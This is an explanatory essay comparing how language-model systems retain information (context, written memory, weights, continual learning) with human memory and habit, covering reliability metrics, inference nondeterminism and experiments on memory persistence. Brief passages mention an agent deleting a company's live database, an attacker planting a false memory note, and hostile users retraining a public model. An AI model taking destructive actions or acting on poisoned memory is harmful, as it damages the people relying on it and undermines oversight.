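# Memory, Continual Learning and the Reliability of AI Systems, Compared with Human Memory and Habit

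## How language models remember, and what reliability means

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text piece by piece. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models. By itself, a language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, whereas people remember what happened yesterday and what they promised, and keep habits formed over years of repetition.

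People disagree about whether this difference makes AI systems less reliable. Some argue that a system with no memory of its past cannot keep to its earlier decisions or learn from its mistakes, so it should not be called reliable. Others argue that people can trust a system when it stays as it was when they tested it, and that memory makes this harder. Both views depend on where a model stores information and on what "reliable" means.

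### Where a model holds information

A model's *weights* are the numbers that determine how it responds to text. In training, the developer has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with what came next, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training reward the kinds of answer the developer wants. The weights hold the model's general knowledge, such as French grammar or the boiling point of water, as well as its usual manner. A *fixed model* is one whose weights do not change while people use it.

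The *context* is the text available to a model when it answers. It includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents or notes the surrounding software supplies. The context lasts for only one *session*, which is a single conversation or task.

*Written memory* is text or another record that the software stores outside the weights and puts back into the context when it seems useful. It is one kind of *persistent memory*, which is anything a system keeps from one session and can use in a later one.

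Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of memory in AI agents (language models that act through software tools as well as answering questions), bring the three together in a short formula:

a_t ~ π_θ(a_t | I, o_t, m_t), where m_t = Retrieve(M, o_t)

Here a_t is the agent's action at step t, and θ stands for the weights. The weights fix a rule, π_θ, that gives every possible action a probability, and the agent draws its action according to those probabilities. The rule takes three inputs, all in the context: the standing instructions I, the current observation o_t (such as a user's latest message), and m_t, a selection from the written memory M. M can hold thousands of notes, but a note affects the answer only after a search picks it out and places it in the context.

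When a session ends, the model's weights stay the same but its context is lost. According to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), an agent then loses the observations it gathered, the tool outputs it relied on, and the sub-goals it tried and abandoned. Its effects on the world remain, such as the files it changed and the emails it sent. The company may well keep a transcript, but the transcript works as memory only if software feeds it back to the model.

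A fixed model stores nothing from its context in its weights, however long the conversation runs. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* likens this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on editing essays with a model. Patel says its suggestions are bad for the first few paragraphs, become good once he has rewritten a paragraph and shown it the result, and are bad again in the next session. Zvi replies that Patel could save some examples of that style and supply them at the start. This written memory, kept by hand, probably recovers a good part of what the session lost, but only what somebody thought to write down.

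### One correction, from Monday to Tuesday

Suppose that on Monday an accountant asks a model to summarize first-quarter sales. The model adds up January to March. The accountant replies that the company's financial year begins in April, and the model corrects the summary. On Tuesday the accountant opens a new session and asks for first-quarter travel costs.

With a fixed model and no persistent memory, Monday's correction did its work by being in the context, and the context has gone. The weights are the same numbers as on Monday morning. Tuesday's question therefore meets the very model that made the mistake, with the same tendency to take the first quarter as January to March, and the accountant has to explain again. The correction would have kept its force for as long as Monday's session stayed open, or at least for as long as its text stayed in the context. (Software often shortens a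 long context by summarising it, and details drop out. Patel reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, will often undo an improvement after such a summary, because the explanation for it has gone.)

With written memory, the software saves a note on Monday, perhaps "The user's company starts its financial year in April". On Tuesday it searches the store, finds the note and adds it to the context, and the model gives a different answer even though its weights haven't changed. This works only if the system saved the note, worded it correctly, found it when asked about travel costs, and took proper account of it in the answer. If any of these steps fails, the old mistake returns. However, the accountant can open the note and read it, and if the company moves its financial year, somebody can change one line.

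In a system whose weights update, the software turns Monday's correction into a training signal and adjusts the weights. If the adjustment succeeds, Tuesday's model will treat the first quarter as starting in April, even with an empty context and no saved note. But the accountant has no line of text to inspect or delete, because the change is spread across weights that contribute to many other answers. The lesson stays private if the accountant has a private copy of the weights. If all customers share one set, the lesson could affect answers for a company whose year begins in January, or, more likely, one person's correction could be lost among millions of others and have no noticeable effect.

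### What current products keep

The widely used assistants now have written memory, which is on by default for most individual users. In October 2025, Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) described Claude's memory as a feature for paying subscribers and compared chatbots without memory to "brilliant interns who forget everything once the meeting ends". As of late 2026, Claude's free plan includes memory by default. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves memory during the conversation as a set of separate topics. A user can open a topic and correct it, and the correction applies to all later conversations, which is almost exactly the accountant's case. On paid plans, Claude can also search old conversations. These are stored separately from memory, so deleting a conversation does not delete the memory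 entries that came from it. Users can switch memory off for a single chat or open an incognito chat, which adds nothing to memory.

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed. In April 2024, OpenAI introduced saved memories, short notes that ChatGPT wrote mostly when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember". The notes went out of date, and anything nobody had flagged was lost. A year later, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that builds a general picture of the user from past chats. The 2026 version also updates that picture as time passes, so that an entry about an upcoming trip to Singapore later describes the trip as past. This is a step towards what psychologists call *consolidation*, in which many single experiences become a general lesson, although ChatGPT still receives the picture through its context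 and does not store it in its weights.

The wider coverage makes it harder for users to see what ChatGPT remembers and uses. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes a memory summary that users can read and correct, but warns that the summary may omit details and that the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that shaped it. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. It searches this material only when something in it seems likely to help.

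Google's Gemini has a similar pair of mechanisms. Users can ask it to save particular facts, which they can later edit or delete, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. It also picks up details and preferences from past conversations automatically, under a setting that Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes as on by default. In June 2026, 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* reported that this memory had reached Gemini Live, the spoken version. Users can also transfer memory from a rival assistant by asking it for a summary of what it has stored and pasting the answer into Gemini. This shows that this kind of memory is text stored outside any particular model.

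None of these companies describes an assistant whose weights change during a conversation. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a model it did well has no effect on its weights. The article considers this fortunate for now, because hostile users could otherwise train a public model to be racist and well-meaning users could erode its original training. Developers instead gather feedback, train a new version, evaluate it and release it. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes this cycle as separate from use, so that a model is never learning and talking to users at the same time. The same article adds that every interaction starts fresh, which is still true of the weights but not of a product with memory turned on. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information for training when the user's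 settings allow it, so a personal conversation can also contribute to a later model, though not in time to help the accountant on Tuesday.

The closest thing to an exception comes from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, on its customers' behaviour. (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.) In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from real sessions. It turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and tests the result. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the customer's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages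 fell by 3.13%.

Even so, Composer is best thought of as a rapid succession of fixed models. Each version stays fixed during the hours customers use it, and a programmer's correction affects later versions, if at all, only as a tiny part of a signal pooled from all users. But Composer does show that the gap between versions, which lasts weeks or months for most models, has no natural lower limit.

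### What counts as continual learning

A system learns continually if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, that is, while it is in use. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* uses much the same working definition, and it deliberately leaves open what part of the system changes. The candidates are:

- the weights, either all of them or a small added set;
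- the context, if the system carries it, or a compressed version of it, from one task into the next;
- the memory store, which usually holds text but can also hold numerical records of the network's internal activity that no person can read;
- the scaffold, meaning the ordinary program around the model that decides when to call it and what to do with its output;
- the tools, when an agent writes a new one and keeps it for later.

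By this definition, an assistant that saved a note about the financial year has learned continually, if only a little. Systems differ in how much they gain from each experience and in whether new learning damages old abilities. Researchers call severe damage of this kind in a neural network *catastrophic forgetting*. Many people use "continual learning" to mean only changes to the weights. Arguments about it often go wrong as a result, because a fault in an editable note and a fault in the weights need quite different remedies.

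### What reliability means

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability in four parts, modelled on the practice of engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants. These engineers ask for more than the everyday meaning of the word, by which a reliable system is one that works.

*Consistency* means giving the same result when a task is repeated under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues apply it to whether an agent succeeds, the steps it takes, and the time and money it spends. *Robustness* means continuing to perform well when conditions change in ways that should not matter, such as when a tool times out, a database returns its columns in another order, or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". It is measured as the share of normal accuracy the agent keeps under such changes. *Predictability*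 is how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its success. A predictable agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. *Safety*, in the narrow sense used here, is how often an agent breaks the limits set for it and how much harm follows. An accuracy score does not capture this harm, since it counts a formatting error and the deletion of a company's live database as one failure each.

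Average accuracy can hide all of this, as the formula for outcome consistency shows. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of its result is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from one gives (2p − 1)², the consistency score for that task. The agent's overall score is the average across all tasks.

Two hypothetical agents each handle ten kinds of refund request. The first gets eight kinds right every time and the other two wrong every time. The second gets each kind right four times out of five. Both are 80% accurate. The first scores 1 for consistency, the maximum, and its owner can send the two troublesome kinds to a member of staff. The second scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, and its owner can't safely leave any kind of request to it. An agent that gets every request wrong every time also scores 1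 for consistency, although its accuracy is zero.

A high consistency score is not evidence that a system is good, and Rabanser and colleagues intend their measures to be used alongside accuracy. They also leave safety out of the overall average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still get an excellent score. In their tests of 15 models, reliability had improved much less than ability.

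None of the definition's four parts measures whether a system improves, and this gap matters for any argument about memory. An agent that wrongly takes the first quarter as January to March on both Monday and Tuesday is perfectly consistent. If it instead learned from a correction on Monday and got Tuesday's task right, an evaluator who counted the two days as repeats of one task would give it zero for consistency. The evaluator could reply that the conditions had changed, since by Tuesday the system had a note it had lacked on Monday. That is a fair reply, but someone then has to decide whether a system's own past is one of the test conditions or part of what the test measures.

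### The two cases

The case for memory draws on a complaint common among people who build agents. Luo and colleagues write that a model's lack of any lasting state hinders it from staying logically consistent over long tasks and keeps it from learning from earlier ones, so that the same errors recur. Gradient Flow gives the view from inside a business: staff patch the instructions, close the ticket, and in time meet the same class of mistake again, with a system often no better on day 500 than on day one. In premises, the case runs:

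1. A reliable system keeps to what it has decided or undertaken unless it has a reason to change, and it stops making a mistake once somebody has corrected it.
2. It can do these things only if something from the earlier occasion persists and affects what it does on the later one.
3. A fixed model without persistent memory keeps nothing from one session to the next.
4. Therefore a fixed model without persistent memory cannot be reliable from one session to the next, and it needs memory of some kind, in writing or in the weights, to become so.

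The case for a fixed model starts from the convenience of forgetting. When an agent resets after each task, Ding and colleagues observe, most of a designer's reasoning about safety and correctness shrinks to a single episode, because nothing from the past can reach into it. They do not themselves conclude that agents should always reset, and they count less repeated work and a better fit to each user among the benefits of persistence. Others press the point about testing further, as the title of the Oxford article does. The premises are these:

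1. People are entitled to rely on a system only if they have evidence of how it will behave, and much of that evidence comes from tests before release.
2. A test is evidence about the system in use only to the extent that whatever determines its behaviour has stayed the same since the test.
3. A fixed model without persistent memory meets this condition, because its weights are the ones that the testers examined and no earlier session can affect the present one.
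4. Persistent memory and continual learning break the condition. They add something after the test that alters behaviour and that no tester has seen, and the alteration may be for the worse, as when a note goes out of date, an attacker plants a false one, or new training erases an old ability.
5. Therefore a system is reliable only if the system that people tested is the one that keeps running.

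## Whether continual learning makes a system less deterministic

The common objection that learning in use brings chance into a previously deterministic system mixes up four properties. A system is *deterministic* if its complete state and its input fix its output. It is *repeatable*, as far as a user can tell, if the same question gets the same answer each time. It is *predictable* if somebody can work out beforehand what it will do. Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability in a narrower sense, as the match between confidence and success. A system is *history-dependent* if its response to an input depends on what it encountered earlier.

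Everyday systems combine these properties in different ways. A bank account is history-dependent but deterministic. The same £10 deposit leaves one customer with £15 and another with £500, and anyone with the statement can predict the new balance exactly. Programs that scramble passwords into codes are deterministic and repeatable, yet nobody can predict a code without running the program. A fair coin's tosses don't depend on earlier ones, and nobody can predict the next one.

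Continual learning makes a system's behavior depend on its history, but doesn't necessarily make the system less deterministic. Even fixed models often give different outputs for the same input, for reasons unrelated to learning.

### Why a fixed model can answer the same question differently

Some of the variation is deliberate. The software around a language model draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same text and the same weights should always give the same answer, but in practice they often don't. Horace He explained why in a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

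Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network to a limited number of digits, so they round after each addition, and the total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it gets 1004, which rounds to 1000. Adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1008, which rounds to 1010. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

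According to the article, the programs that run a language model add their numbers in a fixed order for a given workload. Many engineers had attributed changes in the order to the graphics processor (GPU), which does thousands of calculations at once that finish in an unpredictable sequence. But a GPU that repeats one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times returns exactly the same digits each time.

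But the workload changes from moment to moment. A server groups requests from many users into a *batch* and processes them together. When the batch is large, each of the processor's cores can compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a long sum between several cores and adds up their partial results. This regroups the additions, which changes the rounding. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so the same request can produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times.

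The server as a whole is still deterministic, so exactly the same set of requests would produce exactly the same answers. Each user sees only their own request, so the effect of the others looks random. Those other requests change the answer only through rounding, and none of their content enters it.

A difference in the last digit usually has no effect on the text. But when the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied, it can reverse their order. The model then continues a different text, and the two answers may become more different as they go on.

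To measure the effect, the lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab repeated the test with *batch-invariant* code, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

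Queens is part of New York City, so that first fork did no harm. Other forks change the substance of an answer. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server and found that the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, about one in forty. A single run can therefore be misleading about whether a model solves a particular problem. The figure counts changes in either direction, so it doesn't show that a busy server makes a model worse at mathematics.

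### How widely people use batch-invariant code

Batch-invariant code spread quickly among the open-source programs that run models on servers. SGLang gained a deterministic mode in the same month as the article, built on the lab's code, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). vLLM has one too, but operators have to switch it on, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes it as a beta feature. Among model developers, DeepSeek has publicly reported the broadest adoption. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant code that covers both training and use, with very little loss of speed.

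Speed has been the main obstacle elsewhere. In the lab's first version, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 even after some improvement. *LLM-42* (2026) reported that a single request needing determinism forced its whole batch through the slower code, cutting the server's output by 56%. It concluded in January 2026 that people used deterministic running mostly for debugging and verification. By November, Xin and colleagues had nearly eliminated the slowdown. In their tests, existing deterministic modes took about 1.6 to 10 times as long per token as the standard settings, while their own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

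The deterministic modes also have gaps. Besides varying the batch size, a server may read a long prompt in one go or in pieces, and it may reuse stored intermediate results when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call a whole system deterministic if, with the model and its installation held fixed, the same prompt and the same starting point for the random draws always produce exactly the same raw scores for the next token. They tested two configurations of each engine's deterministic mode against this standard. On the model Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four passed every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, all four failed some comparisons of every kind, and vLLM's mode failed all 90 comparisons in which the engine had split the prompt differently. Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, and different scores don't always lead to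 different text. The researchers' own engine passed all 5,488 of its comparisons, but it is slower than the standard settings.

An earlier request can affect a later one even on a fixed model with no persistent memory. In tests of vLLM with its standard settings, only 3 of 14 comparisons matched when the engine reused results stored from an earlier request. The effect is confined to rounding, so the model learns nothing from the earlier request. The case for a fixed model assumes that no earlier session can affect the present one, which is true of content but not of exact numerical values.

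Customers of the large commercial services can't count on getting the same output from the same input. In *Create chat completion*, OpenAI marks its setting for repeatable sampling as deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop relying on it, and says it never guaranteed determinism. Anthropic's *Method* says that even temperature 0 does not make results fully deterministic. Some newer models don't allow temperature 0 at all. AWS's *Anthropic — Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only temperature that model accepts, and Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says the same restriction applies to the next version.

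### What learning adds

An idealized fixed model is a function of three things:

output = f(weights, context, seed)

The *seed* is the number from which software generates its random draws, and the same seed always gives the same draws. The formula omits the software, the hardware and the state of the batch, which Xin and colleagues include in a longer version. They call a server batch-invariant when the batch does not affect the result. The short formula is exact for a batch-invariant server whose software and hardware stay the same.

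A system that learns in its weights needs a second line:

output at step t = f(weights at t, context at t, seed at t)

weights at t + 1 = U(weights at t, context at t, output at t, feedback at t)

U is the update rule, and feedback is the response from the user or the surroundings, such as the accountant's correction about the financial year. In a system with written memory, the weights stay constant and the store of notes replaces them in the second line.

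Updating the weights does not require chance. Some update rules use random numbers, for instance to shuffle training examples, but the operator can record that seed too. Anyone who starts from the same weights and replays the same contexts, seeds and feedback through the same rule will get the same new weights, provided the arithmetic is the same. The output is still a function of its inputs, which now include everything that has happened to the system since it started.

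A very small learner makes this easier to check. It holds one value, which starts at 0, and after each observation the value moves halfway towards what it observed:

new value = old value + ½ × (observation − old value)

If the learner observes 1 and then 0, its value rises from 0 to 0.5 and then falls to 0.25. If it observes 0 and then 1, its value stays at 0 and then rises to 0.5. The observations and the update rule are the same in both cases, so the difference in the final value comes entirely from the order. Repeating either sequence from 0 gives the same result every time.

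Order matters here because recent observations count for more. The latest one contributes half its value, the one before it a quarter, the one before that an eighth, and so on. A learner that kept a plain average would reach 0.5 in either order. It would still be history-dependent, since observing 1 twice would leave it at 1.

Neural networks are closer to the halfway rule than to the average. The usual training method, gradient descent, moves the weights slightly towards fitting the current examples, and for a single number with a suitable step size it is exactly the halfway rule. If the accountant whose year begins in April and a colleague whose year begins in January both correct a shared model that learns this way, the later correction may well have more influence on the model's next answer.

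Learning therefore makes a system's answers depend on its history, but adds randomness only if the update rule contains some. A user who asks the same question on Monday and Tuesday and gets different answers can't tell from the answers alone whether the system sampled a different token or learned something overnight. The operator of a deterministic system can find out by restoring Monday's state and asking again.

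### How small differences grow

Once a system's outputs feed its updates, a rounding difference can have lasting effects, though it does not always. If two copies of the halfway learner start 0.000002 apart and receive the same observations from outside, each observation halves the gap, and the copies soon become almost identical.

The result changes if the learner learns from its own output. Suppose it outputs 1 when its value is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, then moves its value halfway towards that output. A copy that starts at 0.499999 outputs 0 and falls to about 0.25, then 0.125, while a copy that starts at 0.500001 outputs 1 and rises to about 0.75, then 0.875. After one update, the gap between them has grown from 0.000002 to about 0.5, and it continues to widen towards 1. This growth requires both a sharp threshold, which turns a tiny difference in value into a large difference in output,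 and a loop that feeds the output back into the learner.

A language model makes a discrete choice at every token. In a fixed model without persistent memory, the effects of that choice inside the system end with the session, but with written memory they can last. After the accountant's correction, two copies of an assistant might resolve a near-tie between two tokens differently because of a difference in the last digit of a calculation. One copy then saves the note "The financial year starts in April", while the other saves "First-quarter sales run from April to June". When the accountant asks about travel costs on Tuesday, the first note applies directly, but a search for travel costs may never find the second.

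In reinforcement learning, the program that trains the weights and the program that generates the answers add numbers in different orders. The token probabilities they calculate therefore differ slightly, although the training method usually assumes they are the same. Xin and colleagues found that a training program's probabilities exactly matched those of the generating program on as few as 1% of tokens and at most 48%.

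When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems under these conditions, the model's rewards collapsed partway through. When the lab made the two calculations identical to the last digit, training ran smoothly. In the comparison by Xin and colleagues, a run on a standard engine also collapsed, while one with matching arithmetic stayed stable.

The lab also kept training stable with less compute by leaving the mismatch in place and weighting each example to correct for the difference between the two probabilities. Small numerical differences therefore need not destabilize a learning system if its update rule corrects for them. The experiments concern a persistent mismatch between two programs during training, so they do not measure how quickly two copies of a deployed learner would diverge. They are still relevant to products, because Cursor also retrains Composer by reinforcement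 learning.

### Von Foerster's two kinds of machine

The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster, who studied feedback and control in machines and living things, drew a distinction that separates determinism from predictability. A *trivial machine* connects each input to an output by a fixed rule, so the same input always gives the same output. A *non-trivial machine* also has an internal state. The state helps to determine the output, and each input may change the state. In symbols, with x for the input, y for the output and z for the state:

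trivial machine: y = F(x)

non-trivial machine: y = F(x, z), and next z = G(x, z)

Both kinds are deterministic, but they differ in what an outside observer can find out. Suppose a box has two buttons, A and B, and two lamps, red and green. In its first state, A lights the red lamp and B lights the green one. In its second state, A lights the green lamp and B lights the red one. Pressing B also switches the box to its other state, but pressing A does not. An observer who presses A, A, B, A, B, A sees red, red, green, green, red, red. Button A has lit the red lamp twice, then the green one, then the red one again. The box looks faulty or random to someone who doesn't know about the hidden state, although its builder could have predicted every flash.

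The number of possible machines rises rapidly with the number of internal states. With four inputs and four outputs, there are 4⁴, or 256, trivial machines. If the machine has two internal states, each of the eight combinations of input and state leads to one of four outputs and one of two next states. That gives 8⁸ possible wirings, or nearly 17 million. With four states there are 16¹⁶, or about 18 billion billion. Some of these wirings behave identically, but far too many remain for an observer to try them one by one.

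Von Foerster concluded that an observer cannot, in practice, work out a non-trivial machine from its behaviour, even though its builder fully determined how it behaves. The conclusion is strongest when the observer does not know how many states the machine has. A box that has lit the red lamp a thousand times in a row may contain a counter that changes the rule on the next press, and no finite record can rule this out. An observer who knows that a box has only two states can often work out its wiring from a well-chosen series of presses. The practical difficulty therefore depends on how much hidden state the machine has.

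With memory off, a fixed model in a new session is close to a trivial machine if its input includes the whole context and the seed. During a conversation, the context acts as an internal state, but the user can read most of it. Written memory carries a state from one session to the next, and the user may see only part of it. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in ChatGPT's memory summary. When the weights change, people can copy the state but can't usefully read it. Each step, from context to written memory to changing weights, leaves the system as deterministic as before but makes it harder for the user to predict and gives testers more states to cover.

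Von Foerster remarked that people generally want their machines to be trivial. They expect a car to start whenever they turn the key, and they call a mechanic when it doesn't. The case for a fixed model rests on much the same preference, but the case for memory depends on something no trivial machine can do. The accountant wants a question about the first quarter to get a different answer on Tuesday than it would have got on Monday, and only a machine with an internal state can change its answer because of what happened in between.

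Unlike von Foerster's observer, an operator of an AI system can also copy the system's state, try one input, restore the copy, and try another. With the box, this would mean pressing A, putting the box back as it was, and pressing B. Nobody can do this with a person. A customer who reaches the system only through a chat window usually can't do it either, so how well someone can predict a learning system depends a good deal on whether they have access to its state.

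### Whether a changed system can be put back

Restoring a system works only if the operator restores every part that changed. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested what happens when an operator restores only the most visible part. The agent had a persistent memory and a written self-description, which was part of its instructions. The original description asked for careful answers that acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that asked for brief, decisive answers with few caveats. The agent then had a series of interactions in which users rewarded speed and confidence, and it decided which interactions to store in memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original description and left the memory in place.

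The test used five ambiguous workplace decisions, such as how to handle a suspicious payment or when to install a security patch given incomplete information. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the answers, and the larger GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each one showed the decisive style.

| Condition | Decisive style | Match with the current self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 |
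| New description, no memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| New description, with memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The new description had raised the score by 5 points, from 2.0 to 7.0, and 3.4 of those points remained after the restoration. Tallam divides 3.4 by 5 to get a *hysteresis ratio* of 0.68, meaning that about two-thirds of the change survived. (Hysteresis is the persistence of an effect after its cause has gone.) Checking the self-description would not have revealed this, because it was back in its original form.

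Tallam calls the result preliminary because the experiment used one family of models and a small set of handwritten tasks. The cause of the remaining change is also unclear. The stored interactions recorded users who liked quick, confident answers, and such memories might have made the agent more decisive even if nobody had changed its self-description. The experiment had no condition that combined the original description with the same experiences from the start. It therefore supports the claim that memory can keep affecting behaviour after an operator restores the instructions, but does not establish that the temporary description had a lasting effect of its own.

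In a second experiment, Tallam removed the judge model and used two models from different companies, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The memory was a fixed set of 50 general technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. Tallam measured numerically how far the meaning of each answer was from that of the answer from the original setup. The average hysteresis ratios were 0.78 and 0.80, which look even stronger than the first result.

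Those ratios are much less impressive in light of the underlying distances. GPT-4o mini's answers were 0.153 away from the original ones when only the description had changed, and 0.149 away when Tallam had restored the description but kept the memory. For Claude Haiku, the distances were 0.130 and 0.145. Tallam points out that almost any change to the context might shift answers by about this much, and that the experiment can't separate such a general effect from a lasting influence of the earlier period. The distance for the original setup is automatically zero, because Tallam compared each answer with itself. The figures therefore don't show how far apart two runs of an unchanged agent would be, and fixed models often give different answers when rerun on the same input.

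The paper does not test what happens when the operator both restores the description and clears the memory. Tallam plans to include this comparison in a larger study, and notes that the model would then receive the same input as in the original setup. This is good news for anyone who runs an agent with written memory. If the weights have not changed and the description and notes are back as they were, the agent retains nothing from the intervening period. Its answers may still vary from run to run for the reasons that Thinking Machines Lab describes, but not because of anything that happened during that period.

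Finding every note affected by a mistaken fact can take work, especially where a background process like ChatGPT's has merged the fact into its description of the user. Restoring an earlier copy of the whole memory store avoids the search.

Weights are harder to repair piece by piece. Training on an opposite example doesn't restore the earlier weights. The halfway learner's value goes from 0 to 0.5 after it observes 1, but observing 0 then takes it to 0.25, not back to 0. With a record of the observations, someone could calculate how much each one contributed to this simple learner's value and subtract it. This doesn't work for a neural network, because the effect of each example depends on the weights at the time, and later examples build on the result. The dependable way to undo a change is to save a copy of the weights beforehand and reload it.

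Loading an old copy also removes everything useful the system has learned since. An operator who restores last Friday's weights to remove one bad lesson also loses the accountant's correction from Monday. The operator can replay the week's records without the bad lesson, but this does not recreate the week as it would have been, because users were reacting to answers that the lesson had already affected. Some of their corrections would make no sense without it.

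## How human memory and habit keep behaviour stable

Nobody can restore a person to an earlier state, and each day's experience changes the brain a little. Even so, most people behave much the same from one day to the next. Memory seems a natural explanation for this stability, and that is part of the appeal of giving AI systems memory.

People with severe amnesia have lost much of their remembered past, but their behaviour changes less than one might expect. This is because memory includes several abilities that depend on different parts of the brain, and some of these keep behaviour steady without recollection.

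### Kinds of memory

Psychologists distinguish *declarative memory*, which a person can bring to mind and state, from *nondeclarative memory*, which shows only in what a person does. Declarative memory includes episodic memory, for events a person has lived through, and *semantic memory*, for facts a person remembers without recalling the occasion of learning them. A person uses episodic memory to recall a wet afternoon in Lisbon and semantic memory to know that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. The most important kind of nondeclarative memory here is *procedural memory*, which covers skills and habits.

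The table follows the classification in *Stress Effects on Multiple Memory System Interactions* (Ness and Calabrese, 2015), with details on the cortex from *Common oscillatory mechanisms across multiple memory systems* (Headley and Paré, 2017). The hippocampus lies deep in the temporal lobe on each side of the brain, the striatum lies nearer the centre, and the cortex is the folded outer layer.

| Kind of memory | What it keeps | Main brain structures |
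|---|---|---|
| Episodic | Events one has lived through | Hippocampus and its surroundings in the medial temporal lobe; the diencephalon |
| Semantic | Facts and the meanings of words | The same structures for learning; the cortex for long-term storage |
| Procedural | Skills and habits | Striatum |
| Priming | Easier recognition of something met before | Cortex |
| Conditioning | Learned reflexes and emotional reactions | Cerebellum and amygdala |

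One experience usually leaves traces in several of these systems. A person who repeatedly hears a tone just before a puff of air to the eye will later remember the experiment and also blink at the tone. Headley and Paré point out that the recollection and the learned blink depend on different parts of the brain, so damage can remove one and leave the other.

### What amnesia takes away and what it leaves

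In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's severe epilepsy by removing most of the hippocampus and the tissue around it from both sides of his brain. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* (Gunasekara, Chida and colleagues, 2020) summarises the result. Molaison, known to researchers as H.M., no longer recognised the hospital staff, could not find his way to the bathroom, and kept no memory of daily events. He had also lost some memories from before the operation, including the death of a favourite uncle three years earlier. But his personality and general knowledge seemed unimpaired.

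H.M. could hardly add to that knowledge. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* describes an attempt to teach him eight rare words, such as "quotidian" and "manumit". Seven healthy people learned the meanings in 7.3 trials on average. H.M. had not learned a single word when the researchers stopped after 20 trials, and they estimated that he would have needed 335. Yet *Procedural Learning in Individuals with Amnestic Mild Cognitive Impairment and Alzheimer’s Dementia* (De Wit, Marsiske and colleagues, 2020) recounts that he improved with practice at motor skills such as tracing a shape, without remembering that he had done the task before.

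H.M.'s case alone doesn't prove that skills and recollections depend on separate systems. Tracing might just be easier to learn, so a single damaged system could still support it. To rule this out, researchers look for patients with the opposite pattern, who can form new recollections but have trouble learning skills.

Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, compared amnesic patients with patients who had Parkinson's disease, which impairs the striatum, but no dementia. On each trial the patient saw some of four cards with geometric shapes, predicted sun or rain, and was told whether the prediction was right. Each card made one kind of weather more likely without guaranteeing it, so remembering any single trial helped little, and a person did best by picking up the tendencies gradually.

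The amnesic patients learned to predict the weather as well as healthy people but remembered very little about the training. The Parkinson's patients remembered the training but failed to learn the task. Since each group failed where the other succeeded, a difference in difficulty between the two tests can't alone explain the results.

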